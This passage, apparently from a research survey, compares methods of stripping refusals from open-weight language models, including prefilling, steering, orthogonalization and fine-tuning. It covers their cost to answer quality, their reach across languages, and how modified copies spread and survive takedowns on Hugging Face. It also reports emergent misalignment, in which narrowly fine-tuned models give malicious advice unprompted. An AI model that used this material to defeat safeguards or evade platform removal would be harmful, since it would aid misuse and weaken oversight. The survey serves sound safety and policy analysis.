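- Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a fully compliant model that knows nothing still scores 0.25.
- Multiplying the two averages assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it answers as on the rest. A model that complied only with the easy ones would have the same score as one that complied only with the hard ones.
- Picking a letter is much easier than writing a long set of correct instructions. After harmful fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept its 73% on the biology questions while its trivia answers dropped from 93% to 70%, and the score leaves out this second result.
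- The knowledge questions are mostly harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if models are less capable on truly dangerous questions, their score overestimates the danger.

They chose a proxy because they knew of no test set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

### Side effects of orthogonalization

Trivia questions would not reveal every change in a model. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for changes in judgement with a task that the models never refuse. Each model played a fund's research director. From a fixed set of analysts' reports, it predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, and stated how confident it was. The test covered 60 shares over 18 weeks, with five answers per share each week, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model.

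The study covers 21,600 decisions by a Gemma and a Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters each, in both their original and orthogonalized versions. The original models never refused, so there was no refusal to remove, and any difference between a model's two versions is a side effect of orthogonalization.

The orthogonalized models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, and the difference appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions, but this finding is weaker because he settled on the list of such words only after the runs.

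None of this makes the edited models worse at the task, because neither version could predict the market. The edited models also followed instructions about as well as before. The clearest exception was Gemma. When asked to name an event that would change its answer, the original version gave a specific price or level in 95% of cases and the edited version did so in 85%. The study is therefore good evidence that orthogonalization changes more than refusal, but weak evidence that it lowers quality. The shift probably matters more to a company that uses a modified model to make decisions than to someone who wants answers to forbidden questions.

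The study is a draft by one independent researcher and covers one task, in Polish. Both edited models came from the same publisher, whose exact procedure is not public, so a different version of the edit might have other side effects.

Fafuła also found that a published copy can differ from the original in more than its weights. The modified Gemma came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the system prompt, so he threw out those results and repeated the run with the original template. In an earlier pilot, the two versions were compressed with different software, and the pilot's main finding did not hold up when he used uncompressed models. Young notes a smaller mismatch in his own study. He tested the original Qwen2.5-32B with different evaluation settings from its edited versions, so part of any difference between their scores may come from the settings.

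Removing refusals can also make a model more useful for legitimate work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes orthogonalizing a model that translates and summarises court documents, where descriptions of crimes can trigger refusals. On a standard test, its refusals of harmless requests fell to zero. The share of summaries that sanitised the content fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, though only one automated judge assessed this, and the two models' summaries differed in length. However, the success rate of harmful requests also rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

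### Losses on reasoning tasks

Orthogonalization does more measurable damage when a task takes many steps. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports scores for four reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and hard reasoning puzzles. Removing the refusal direction lowered the scores in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

Some edits also kept the models from finishing their answers. The researchers calculated the refusal direction in two ways, from the end of the request and from the chain of reasoning. When they used the end of the request, 40% of gpt-oss-20b's outputs were incomplete, compared with 2.4% for the original model, and some got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish. When they used the chain of reasoning, only 4% were incomplete. Almost all the answers that gpt-oss-20b completed after the first edit were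 harmful, so a success rate that counted only complete answers would have hidden the damage. The benchmark scores do not reflect this damage either, because they come from the second method.

A small amount of damage could have a larger effect over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%. The chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake falls from 78% to 61%, while accuracy on a one-step question falls by only half a percentage point. This may be why trivia and multiple-choice tests show almost no loss of quality from orthogonalization. But Dombrowski and colleagues also tested chat models without a separate reasoning stage, so the type of model could explain the contrast too.

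Chat models can also lose mathematical ability, depending on the method. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), one method cut Yi-1.5-9B's school mathematics score from about 71% to 52%, while another left it at 72%. On Zephyr-7B, the two methods gave almost identical scores. The damage therefore depends on the combination of model and method, and an attacker who tests the result can often avoid it by switching methods.

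### Quality under inference-time attacks

Prefilling does not change the weights or the request, so the model should keep nearly all its ability. The tests by Struppek and colleagues fit this, with large losses mainly where the prefill skipped the reasoning stage or garbled the text. But the test questions were harmless, and a prefill on a harmful request also fixes the first words of the answer. If those words commit the model to a poor approach, the rest of the answer may be worse in a way that a mathematics test would not detect.

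Decoding manipulation doesn't change the weights either, but the extra randomness that makes a compliant opening more likely also makes mistakes more likely in the rest of the answer. This is a serious drawback for long technical answers, where one wrong figure can spoil the result.

How much steering degrades output depends on the type of steering. Erasing the refusal direction during the run has the same effect as orthogonalization on most models, so it causes the same losses on reasoning tasks. Adding a vector can degrade output more. *LLM-VA* (2026) compares several defences that adjust a model's internal vectors to make it refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They intervene in much the same place as a steering attack. Across 12 models and six benchmarks, the best method kept 95.9% of the original scores on average, and 91.6% on school mathematics. Another method lost 41%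 on average because its large adjustments disrupted the models' internal representations.

### Whether larger models lose less

The Safety Gap Toolkit results suggest that fine-tuning reduces output quality less in larger models. Quality fell by 22 points on the smallest Llama and by 5 on the largest. In the Qwen family, it fell by 14 and 18 points on the two smallest models and by 5 to 8 points on the others. The trend is uneven, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 23 points, slightly more than the smallest. The researchers also had to train the largest Llama using a compressed copy of the model, so size may not fully explain its smaller drop.

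Two studies reached different results on whether the tax from prompt jailbreaks falls as models become larger or more capable. Nikolić and colleagues found no decline between Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports a steep decline across five Claude models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

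The two studies probably disagree because they used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often cannot decode. A more capable model decodes the cipher and then answers normally. The attacks that reduced output quality most in the earlier study rewrite the request, and no model can recover a detail lost in the rewriting. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that once a model can work with a transformed request, it often keeps most of its ability on the task while its refusals fail more sharply.

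Someone who holds the weights can avoid both kinds of damage by asking the question in plain words. The results on prompt jailbreaks therefore probably overstate how much prefilling or a weight change reduces output quality. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of tokens a jailbreak adds to the request, and a prefill usually adds few.

Their finding that performance fell more on questions that need reasoning than on recall may still apply to open-weight models. The loss was 21.8% on graduate-level science and 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. The researchers suggest that small errors build up from step to step, though they did not test this. If they are right, multiple-choice tests understate the loss from any attack that disturbs a model's reasoning,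 including orthogonalization.

It is also unclear whether orthogonalization degrades the output of large reasoning models less than that of smaller ones. The four reasoning models with measured losses have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. In *LLM-VA*, the smallest models tended to lose the most quality, which suggests that larger ones would lose less, but those interventions had a different purpose.

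### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures answer quality for all five routes on the same model. Dombrowski and colleagues cover the two routes that change the weights. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilled answers with those of modified copies, but judged them only by which answers another model preferred. *TamperBench* caps how much ability a model may lose when it selects attacks, so its results don't show how much an unselected attack would reduce that ability.

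The reworded mathematics problems of Nikolić and colleagues could fill this gap. They trigger a model's real refusals and have known answers, so researchers could run every route on one open-weight model and compare accuracy directly. Problems of varying length would also show whether each route reduces accuracy more as the number of reasoning steps grows. Mathematics is still a stand-in for the subjects that matter most, where answers depend on specialised knowledge as well as reasoning.

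## How far one attack carries across requests

Whether the work done to attack one request also covers later ones matters to someone who wants hundreds of harmful answers or cannot predict what they will need to ask. It matters less to someone who wants a single answer, because they can prepare an attack just for that request.

### Preparing once or for every request

Prefilling carries over least across requests. Generic prefills fit any request but are among the weakest, so Struppek and colleagues had a language model write prefills for each request under most of their strategies. A strategy may also work on one model and fail on another. One of their three most successful strategies worked on 92% of requests to one model and 30% to another. Making the model skip its reasoning stage was very effective against gpt-oss, but the Qwen3-Next models usually reasoned anyway.

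Once an attacker has found a suitable prefill strategy, fitting prefills to each request takes little effort because software can write them. Finding a strategy for a new model may take some trial and error. Changes to the decoding settings apply to every request, but the attacker has to sample repeatedly and sort the answers for each one.

Steering, orthogonalization and fine-tuning need only one round of preparation, after which the user can ask about anything in plain words.

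### Coverage of topics

Fine-tuning affects refusals on subjects far from its training examples, probably because different kinds of refusal rely on much of the same internal mechanism. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most of the largest Llama's refusals on biological weapons even with harmless training examples.

Orthogonalization relies on the same overlap, and it leaves gaps where the overlap is incomplete. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, an edited copy of gpt-oss-120b had almost no gap, but an edited copy of Qwen3-Next Thinking gave no harmful answer to about a fifth of the requests. Young's results for the newer Gemma model on malicious-code requests suggest that the gap can also depend on the subject. Models have separate directions for refusing requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities, but these refusals matter little to someone seeking dangerous information.

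If the model still refuses some kinds of request, an attacker can erase more directions, use an optimisation-based edit or fine-tune the model on those requests. Each of these is also a one-time change.

### Coverage of languages

A refusal direction calculated from English requests also works in many other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and tested models from four families. Before any attack, the models refused much less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language.

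Erasing the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the requests, the rate rose to 87%. Erasing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language in which the model normally refuses.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the directions, which are nearly parallel across languages. Suppose r₁ is the direction for English and r₂ the one for German, both of length 1, and let c = r₁·r₂ measure how closely they align. Erasing r₁ from a list that contains r₂ leaves

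r₂ − c r₁,

and the amount of r₂ remaining in it is 1 − c². If c is 0.95, about 10% of the German signal survives. If c is 0.3, 91% survives. (These values of c are only an illustration.)

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports a limit to this pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, tested in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, for which little training text exists. The unmodified model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Erasing the English refusal direction raised the Belarusian rate to 99%, and erasing the Belarusian direction worked almost as well on English requests. But erasing the Bashkir direction left the English rate at 6%, about the same as before.

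Since the model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining refusal each direction removed:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

This is (0.99 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.99, for the English direction on Belarusian requests. It is −1.3 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, because compliance fell from 88% to 72%. The measure is unstable when compliance starts so high, since a few answers can change it greatly, and the study covers a single model. But the results suggest that a usable refusal direction exists only where the model has learned to refuse.

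This limit hardly matters to an attacker, who can calculate the direction from English requests. Someone writing in Tajik may not need to attack this model, although a compliance rate does not measure how good its Tajik answers are.

### Long conversations and long reasoning

There is much less evidence on long conversations, because Struppek and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Ivanova all tested single requests. The way the attacks work suggests that changes to the weights should carry over better than prefills. A prefill controls the opening of one answer, and the model chooses how to open the next one unless the software adds another prefill. However, the earlier harmful answer stays in the context, which may make the model more likely to comply again.

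With some reasoning models, a prefill placed in the reasoning may not stay in the input even for the next answer in the same conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) advises developers to remove the reasoning of earlier answers as a conversation continues, which would delete the prefill and any harmful content that followed it in the reasoning.

A changed model stays changed for the whole conversation, but even a low refusal rate adds up over many turns. If the model refuses 2% of the time at each turn, independently, the chance of at least one refusal over 30 turns is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. A long chain of reasoning also gives the model repeated chances to refuse, which may be one reason erasing a direction works less reliably on reasoning models than on chat models. A user can often ask again after a refusal, but a single refusal may interrupt a program that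 works through many steps unattended.

### Releasing knowledge and teaching it

The sharpest difference between inference-time attacks and fine-tuning is that only fine-tuning can add knowledge to the model. A change to the decoding rule contains no information about the subject of a request, and neither does a refusal direction, which the attacker calculates from requests without using any answers. A prefill contains at most a few words about the subject.

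Fine-tuning examples contain answers, but a small set teaches a model little. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning on harmful examples, the models' knowledge scores barely changed. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning is therefore mostly another way to draw out knowledge the model already has, and teaching it a subject requires much more material on that subject.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) tests how much the training data matter. It studies a defence meant to deceive people who remove a model's safeguards by giving them answers with less correct information. Further training on harmless data did not restore the correct content. Training on unchecked answers from another model restored some of it, while training on plausible but false answers made the model worse. A model without the defence reached almost the same level of correct content after the same training, so most of the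 recovered information seems to have come from the new data.

A model that fails to answer may still have the knowledge. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge after pre-training, a technique called unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that both orthogonalization and fine-tuning often brought unlearned models close to their original accuracy on questions related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Since orthogonalization adds no facts, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, likewise write that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

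### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what the model could do after a skilled attacker had removed its refusals and trained it further. Developers had usually assessed open-weight models by how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to how a modified version would behave. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

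The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third category in its risk framework, because the model was far from a dangerous level there. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further in each domain. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting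 the model use a web browser.

The original gpt-oss model never refused the cybersecurity test challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training improved its results on the hardest challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither version of gpt-oss, nor OpenAI's closed model o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which training on security exercises did little to improve.

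The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to it. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them.

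OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain. Outside experts also reviewed the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The result is useful evidence because OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match. But the company was judging its own release, and its training sets were fairly small. It acknowledges that restoring the material filtered out of pre-training might have raised the scores further. It also notes that when each release is compared with existing models, a series of small increases could eventually take open-weight models to High without any single release seeming to matter.

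### Models trained on filtered data

If a developer keeps a subject out of pre-training, removing the model's refusals should reveal little about it, and an attacker would have to teach the model that subject. The filtering has to be thorough, however. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology data sets, but the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same reduction.

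O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested stricter filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8% to 9% of the total under the strictest filter. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, with no measurable loss of general ability.

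The models had no refusal training, so the researchers could not test how well prefilling or orthogonalization removes refusals. They tried an inference-time attack that alters the model's internal state to draw out correct answers. It recovered little when the model judged each answer separately, but it was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for guessing. A model can score 46% on the original question set without knowing the subject, by always picking the longest answer.

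The models were also fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with defences added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other defences.

Later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. These fractions measure how much the models failed to learn in pre-training, and are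 weak evidence of how much fine-tuning would restore.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that directly in *DETER*. Besides filtering out medical documents, they regularly interrupted pre-training with a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which they call suppression. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens of text this took.

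| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering alone, with little loss in general ability but some in biology. The advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pre-train that model.

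The figure for document filtering, 0.10 million tokens, seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million were not enough. The difference probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to questions. The two measures also gave different results within *DETER*, where suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone, long after catching up with them in predicting medical papers. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because the attack by O'Brien and colleagues was more than 100 times larger even as a share of pre-training.

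*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to filtering that trains a model to confine knowledge of a subject to designated parameters, so that it can be kept out of the released model. It reports that this method resists harmful fine-tuning better than unlearning does. All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading open-weight ones, so it remains uncertain how much training it would take to restore a missing subject in the larger models.

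An attacker can also supply missing knowledge without any training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. A model connected to a search tool can therefore use facts it never learned. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage with a search engine may gain little from the model. But a capable model might still help by combining or explaining what it finds. A second defence made the models worse at using such passages, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried.

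### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour that the attacker did not intend to teach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code and that then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help to someone who asks for it, while a model with emergent misalignment may give harmful advice to someone who asks an innocent question. One possible explanation for emergent misalignment is that training favours any change that makes the training examples more probable. If the examples contain bad code, a general tendency towards harmful answers would do this, as would a narrow habit of writing bad code, and nothing in the examples distinguishes the two.

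*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* indicates that steering can cause emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning does, though a user would notice the incoherent text that strong steering produces. A fine-tuned model can give bad advice fluently, so a test that counts only refusals would miss the problem. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a narrow harmful purpose may also find it less dependable, since it can give its own user malicious advice.

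## How easily each route can be packaged and shared

Many people who want a model without refusals will rely on someone else's work to remove the refusals. How much of that work they can use depends on whether the attack produces a file that ordinary software can open.

### What a person can pass on

An attacker who changes the weights can publish the whole modified model. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, catalogued 8,608 repositories (published folders) of modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good consumer graphics card. Recipients download the files and load them like any other model.

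Someone who fine-tuned with LoRA can publish the adapter alone. With 16 columns in each B and 16 rows in each A, an adapter for the 16-gigabyte model is about 0.8% of its size, or roughly 125 megabytes. The recipient also needs the model the adapter was made for and software that can combine the two.

A program that makes the change is smaller still, because it contains no part of the model. Each recipient downloads the developer's original model and runs the program on it. This requires suitable hardware and some time, but it only has to be done once per model.

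Inference-time attacks produce only settings. A temperature is one number, a prefill is a short piece of text, and a steering vector for one layer of this model would be 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. Anyone can send these in a message, but the recipient's software must apply them on every run. A steering vector also works only on the model it came from, because it is a direction in that model's residual stream.

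The table uses the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the sizes are approximate.

| What a person shares | Size | What the recipient needs | Who does the work, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full modified model | 16 GB | Ordinary software | The sharer, once |
| Quantized copy, 4 bits per weight | 4 GB | Ordinary software, modest hardware | The sharer, once |
| Adapter | 125 MB | The original model and software that loads adapters | The sharer, once |
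| Removal program | Very small | The original model, suitable hardware and some time | Each recipient, once per model |
| Steering vector | 8 KB per layer | The original model and software that alters activations | The recipient's software, at every run |
| Prefill or decoding settings | A little text | The original model and software that allows the change | The recipient or their software, at every request |

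### Whether the effect survives quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, but the software must round every weight to one of only 16 possible values within its small group. If this rounding made modified models refuse again, they would be much harder to spread.

Rounding the weights should not undo orthogonalization. In the earlier toy example, with r = (0.6, 0.8), the edit turned the contribution (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the refusal direction. Rounding each entry to the nearest half gives (1, −0.5), whose component along r is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, compared with 2 before the edit. In general, rounding adds an error matrix E to the edited matrix, so for an input u the model writes r·(Eu) along the refusal direction. There is no reason for this rounding noise to be larger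 when a request is harmful.

The effect of fine-tuning can survive rounding even when it changes weights by less than the gap between two rounding levels. Suppose training raises a group of weights by a tenth of the gap. If the weights are spread evenly between the levels, nine in ten round to the same value as before and one in ten moves up a whole level. The average change is still a tenth of the gap, with some added noise.

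Tests of published copies fit this reasoning. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. A 5-bit copy was the second most compliant model, and compliance had no systematic relation to the degree of compression. But Sokhansanj did not test the same model before and after compression, so the study cannot show how much compression changes a given model's compliance.

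Adapters can also work with compressed weights, since Lermen and colleagues trained theirs on a compressed Llama 2. A steering vector should carry over if compression changes the activations only slightly, but this is inferred, not measured. Prefilling and decoding manipulation don't store any change that compression could remove.

### Who makes the copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count of published copies, covering Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched by keyword in several languages and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models (about 2.4 per original), 547 merges of several models and 178 data sets.

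One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies by other accounts, an average of more than nine each, compared with about 1.9 for the remaining originals.

Usually one person removes a model's safeguards and another compresses it. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) published a single model, while three accounts made 52% of the redistributed copies. The largest of these accounts runs a partly automated service with a public request system, where users have opened about 3,000 discussions. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers. Redistributors take publicly available models, so a producer doesn't need to know how to compress a model for it to reach people with ordinary laptops.

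These figures have several weaknesses:

- 10a Labs relied on one pass by one AI classifier and did not check it against human labels, so its error rate is unknown.
- 21% of the originals carry no sign of the method used. A further 17% are labelled as orthogonalized without naming a tool. The shares for each method are therefore uncertain.
- The counts are of repositories, and two repositories can contain the same weights.
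- The study leaves out private repositories, direct downloads and other sites such as ModelScope, a Chinese platform.

A keyword search also misses models whose names and descriptions do not mention the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead mapped how models on Hugging Face derive from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression, and trained a classifier on that map. Starting from a small set of labelled examples, the classifier identified over 11,000 modified models, some months before 10a Labs finished collecting. The two totals count different things, but together they make it fairly certain that the ecosystem contains around ten thousand repositories.

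The number of copies is a poor measure of use. In Sokhansanj's data, 47.5% of the repositories were marked as quantized (compressed), but these had only 10.1% of the 43 million recorded downloads. The 10.1% is probably too low, because a single account, the one with the most repositories, had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs classifies it as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. Download counts also include repeat downloads by the same person.

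### What automation changed

In late 2025 a developer released a free tool that orthogonalizes a model with a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals.

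The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. If its share was 54% throughout, other methods still produced about 155 originals a month, well above the earlier total of 89. New open-weight releases may have attracted more producers, whatever method they used, but some models in the "other" group may have been made with the same tool and not labelled.

Automation also brought in new people and kept more of them active. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Of the tool's users, 48.7% published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods. One account used the tool to publish versions of 72 model families in 79 days.

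NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 orthogonalized models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A US research consortium on counterterrorism told NPR that orthogonalized models now outnumber those modified in other ways. Orthogonalization may have been easier to automate for people without technical training because it doesn't require examples of harmful answers.

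The tool makes it harder to reduce the supply by deleting models. If Hugging Face deleted every original in the 10a Labs data, producers would replace that number in a little over ten months if they kept making 338 a month. The only models they would need are the developers' own releases, which no platform has a reason to remove.

### Why removing one repository leaves the copies

A compressed copy is a separate set of files under another account, so it still works after Hugging Face removes the original. Copies on private computers also keep working. Some copies are also in catalogues that Hugging Face does not control, such as the one for Ollama, a program for running models at home.

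Suppose a platform has a 90% chance of finding and removing each repository. For an original with two copies, the chance that at least one of the three survives is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For one with nine copies, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If even one survives, the model can spread again, because anyone can duplicate or recompress it.

The copies are hard to find. A platform can detect exact duplicates by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Compression changes the file and therefore its fingerprint, so the platform has to find compressed versions by their names, descriptions and declared links to other models. The mapping method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* could find more copies, but an uploader can leave out the links.

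A platform could affect more copies by acting against a few large redistributors than against many small producers, which is why 10a Labs calls redistributors the ecosystem's narrowest point. However, closing the third-largest redistributor's account would mostly remove ordinary models, since only 6% of the more than 26,000 models it has converted are modified ones. Others could also take over the work, because compressing a model takes little skill.

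The second-largest redistributor, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. It says copies of the models remain elsewhere, but it did not count them.

Users can respond quickly when a platform bans models, as a case involving image models shows. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the sharing site Civitai announced in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, that it would ban models that depict real people. It gave uploaders a short period before removal. Users organised an archive on a chat platform, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The advance notice gave them time to save the models, and a platform that wanted removal to work would give less notice.

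Taking down copies can still matter for people who want a quick download. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts served 85.8% of all recorded downloads, so a platform could remove the most convenient copies. A determined person would find another copy or run the safeguard-removal tool, but a casual one might not.

Users who look for copies elsewhere also have to trust strangers. In November 2026 the Japanese news site Gigazine reported that a security researcher had scanned more than three million repositories on Hugging Face and found malware in five modified models. In one case, the account published compressed copies containing hidden, dormant malicious code, then changed the chat template twelve days after the first upload so that loading the model ran the code. The malware stole saved browser passwords, among other things. Sharing a prefill or a temperature setting as plain text does not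 carry this risk.

### What the platforms have done in 2026

Hugging Face's rules address a model's purpose. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that the policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has only stopped refusing requests does not clearly fall under this ban. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, says users must also reduce the risk of misuse before they upload content that could help generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. According to ConductAtlas, it can also act case by case on models outside its listed categories, without defined criteria.

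Hugging Face can remove modified models, but it seems to do so rarely. In early October 2026 it took down a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that had been given a name advertising it for offensive cyber use. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered several other modified models, one of which required users to accept conditions on a separate page. Other accounts still offered models they described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed safeguards.

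Hugging Face's enforcement has been just as weak where its rules are clearer. Its policy prohibits sexual images made without consent, but AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that only 3% of the hosted image applications it audited moderated their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). A ban on modified language models would be harder to enforce because a reviewer would first have to decide whether a low refusal rate was deliberate.

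Hugging Face also has reasons to stay open. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reported in November 2026 that its policy director, Irene Solaiman, described the platform as necessarily permissive towards contributors. She was discussing hackers who attack such platforms, and worried that the attacks could lead platforms to let only verified members publish models. Verification would also make it harder for a banned redistributor to return under a new name, but it would make publishing harder for independent researchers and hobbyists. In July, over 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which has since bought Hugging Face, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The letter concerned open weights in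 general, and the coverage doesn't mention it taking a position on modified copies.

The removal tool's developer told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms take down orthogonalized models. This is more realistic than preserving the models themselves, since a small program is much easier to copy than thousands of multi-gigabyte files.

### Inference-time attacks inside software or a service

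A programmer could make an inference-time attack easy to share by building a set of prefills or a steering vector into a chat program. Users would see an ordinary chat window and would not have to set up the attack themselves. Unlike a modified model, the program would use the developer's original weights, so a platform would find no altered weights to remove.

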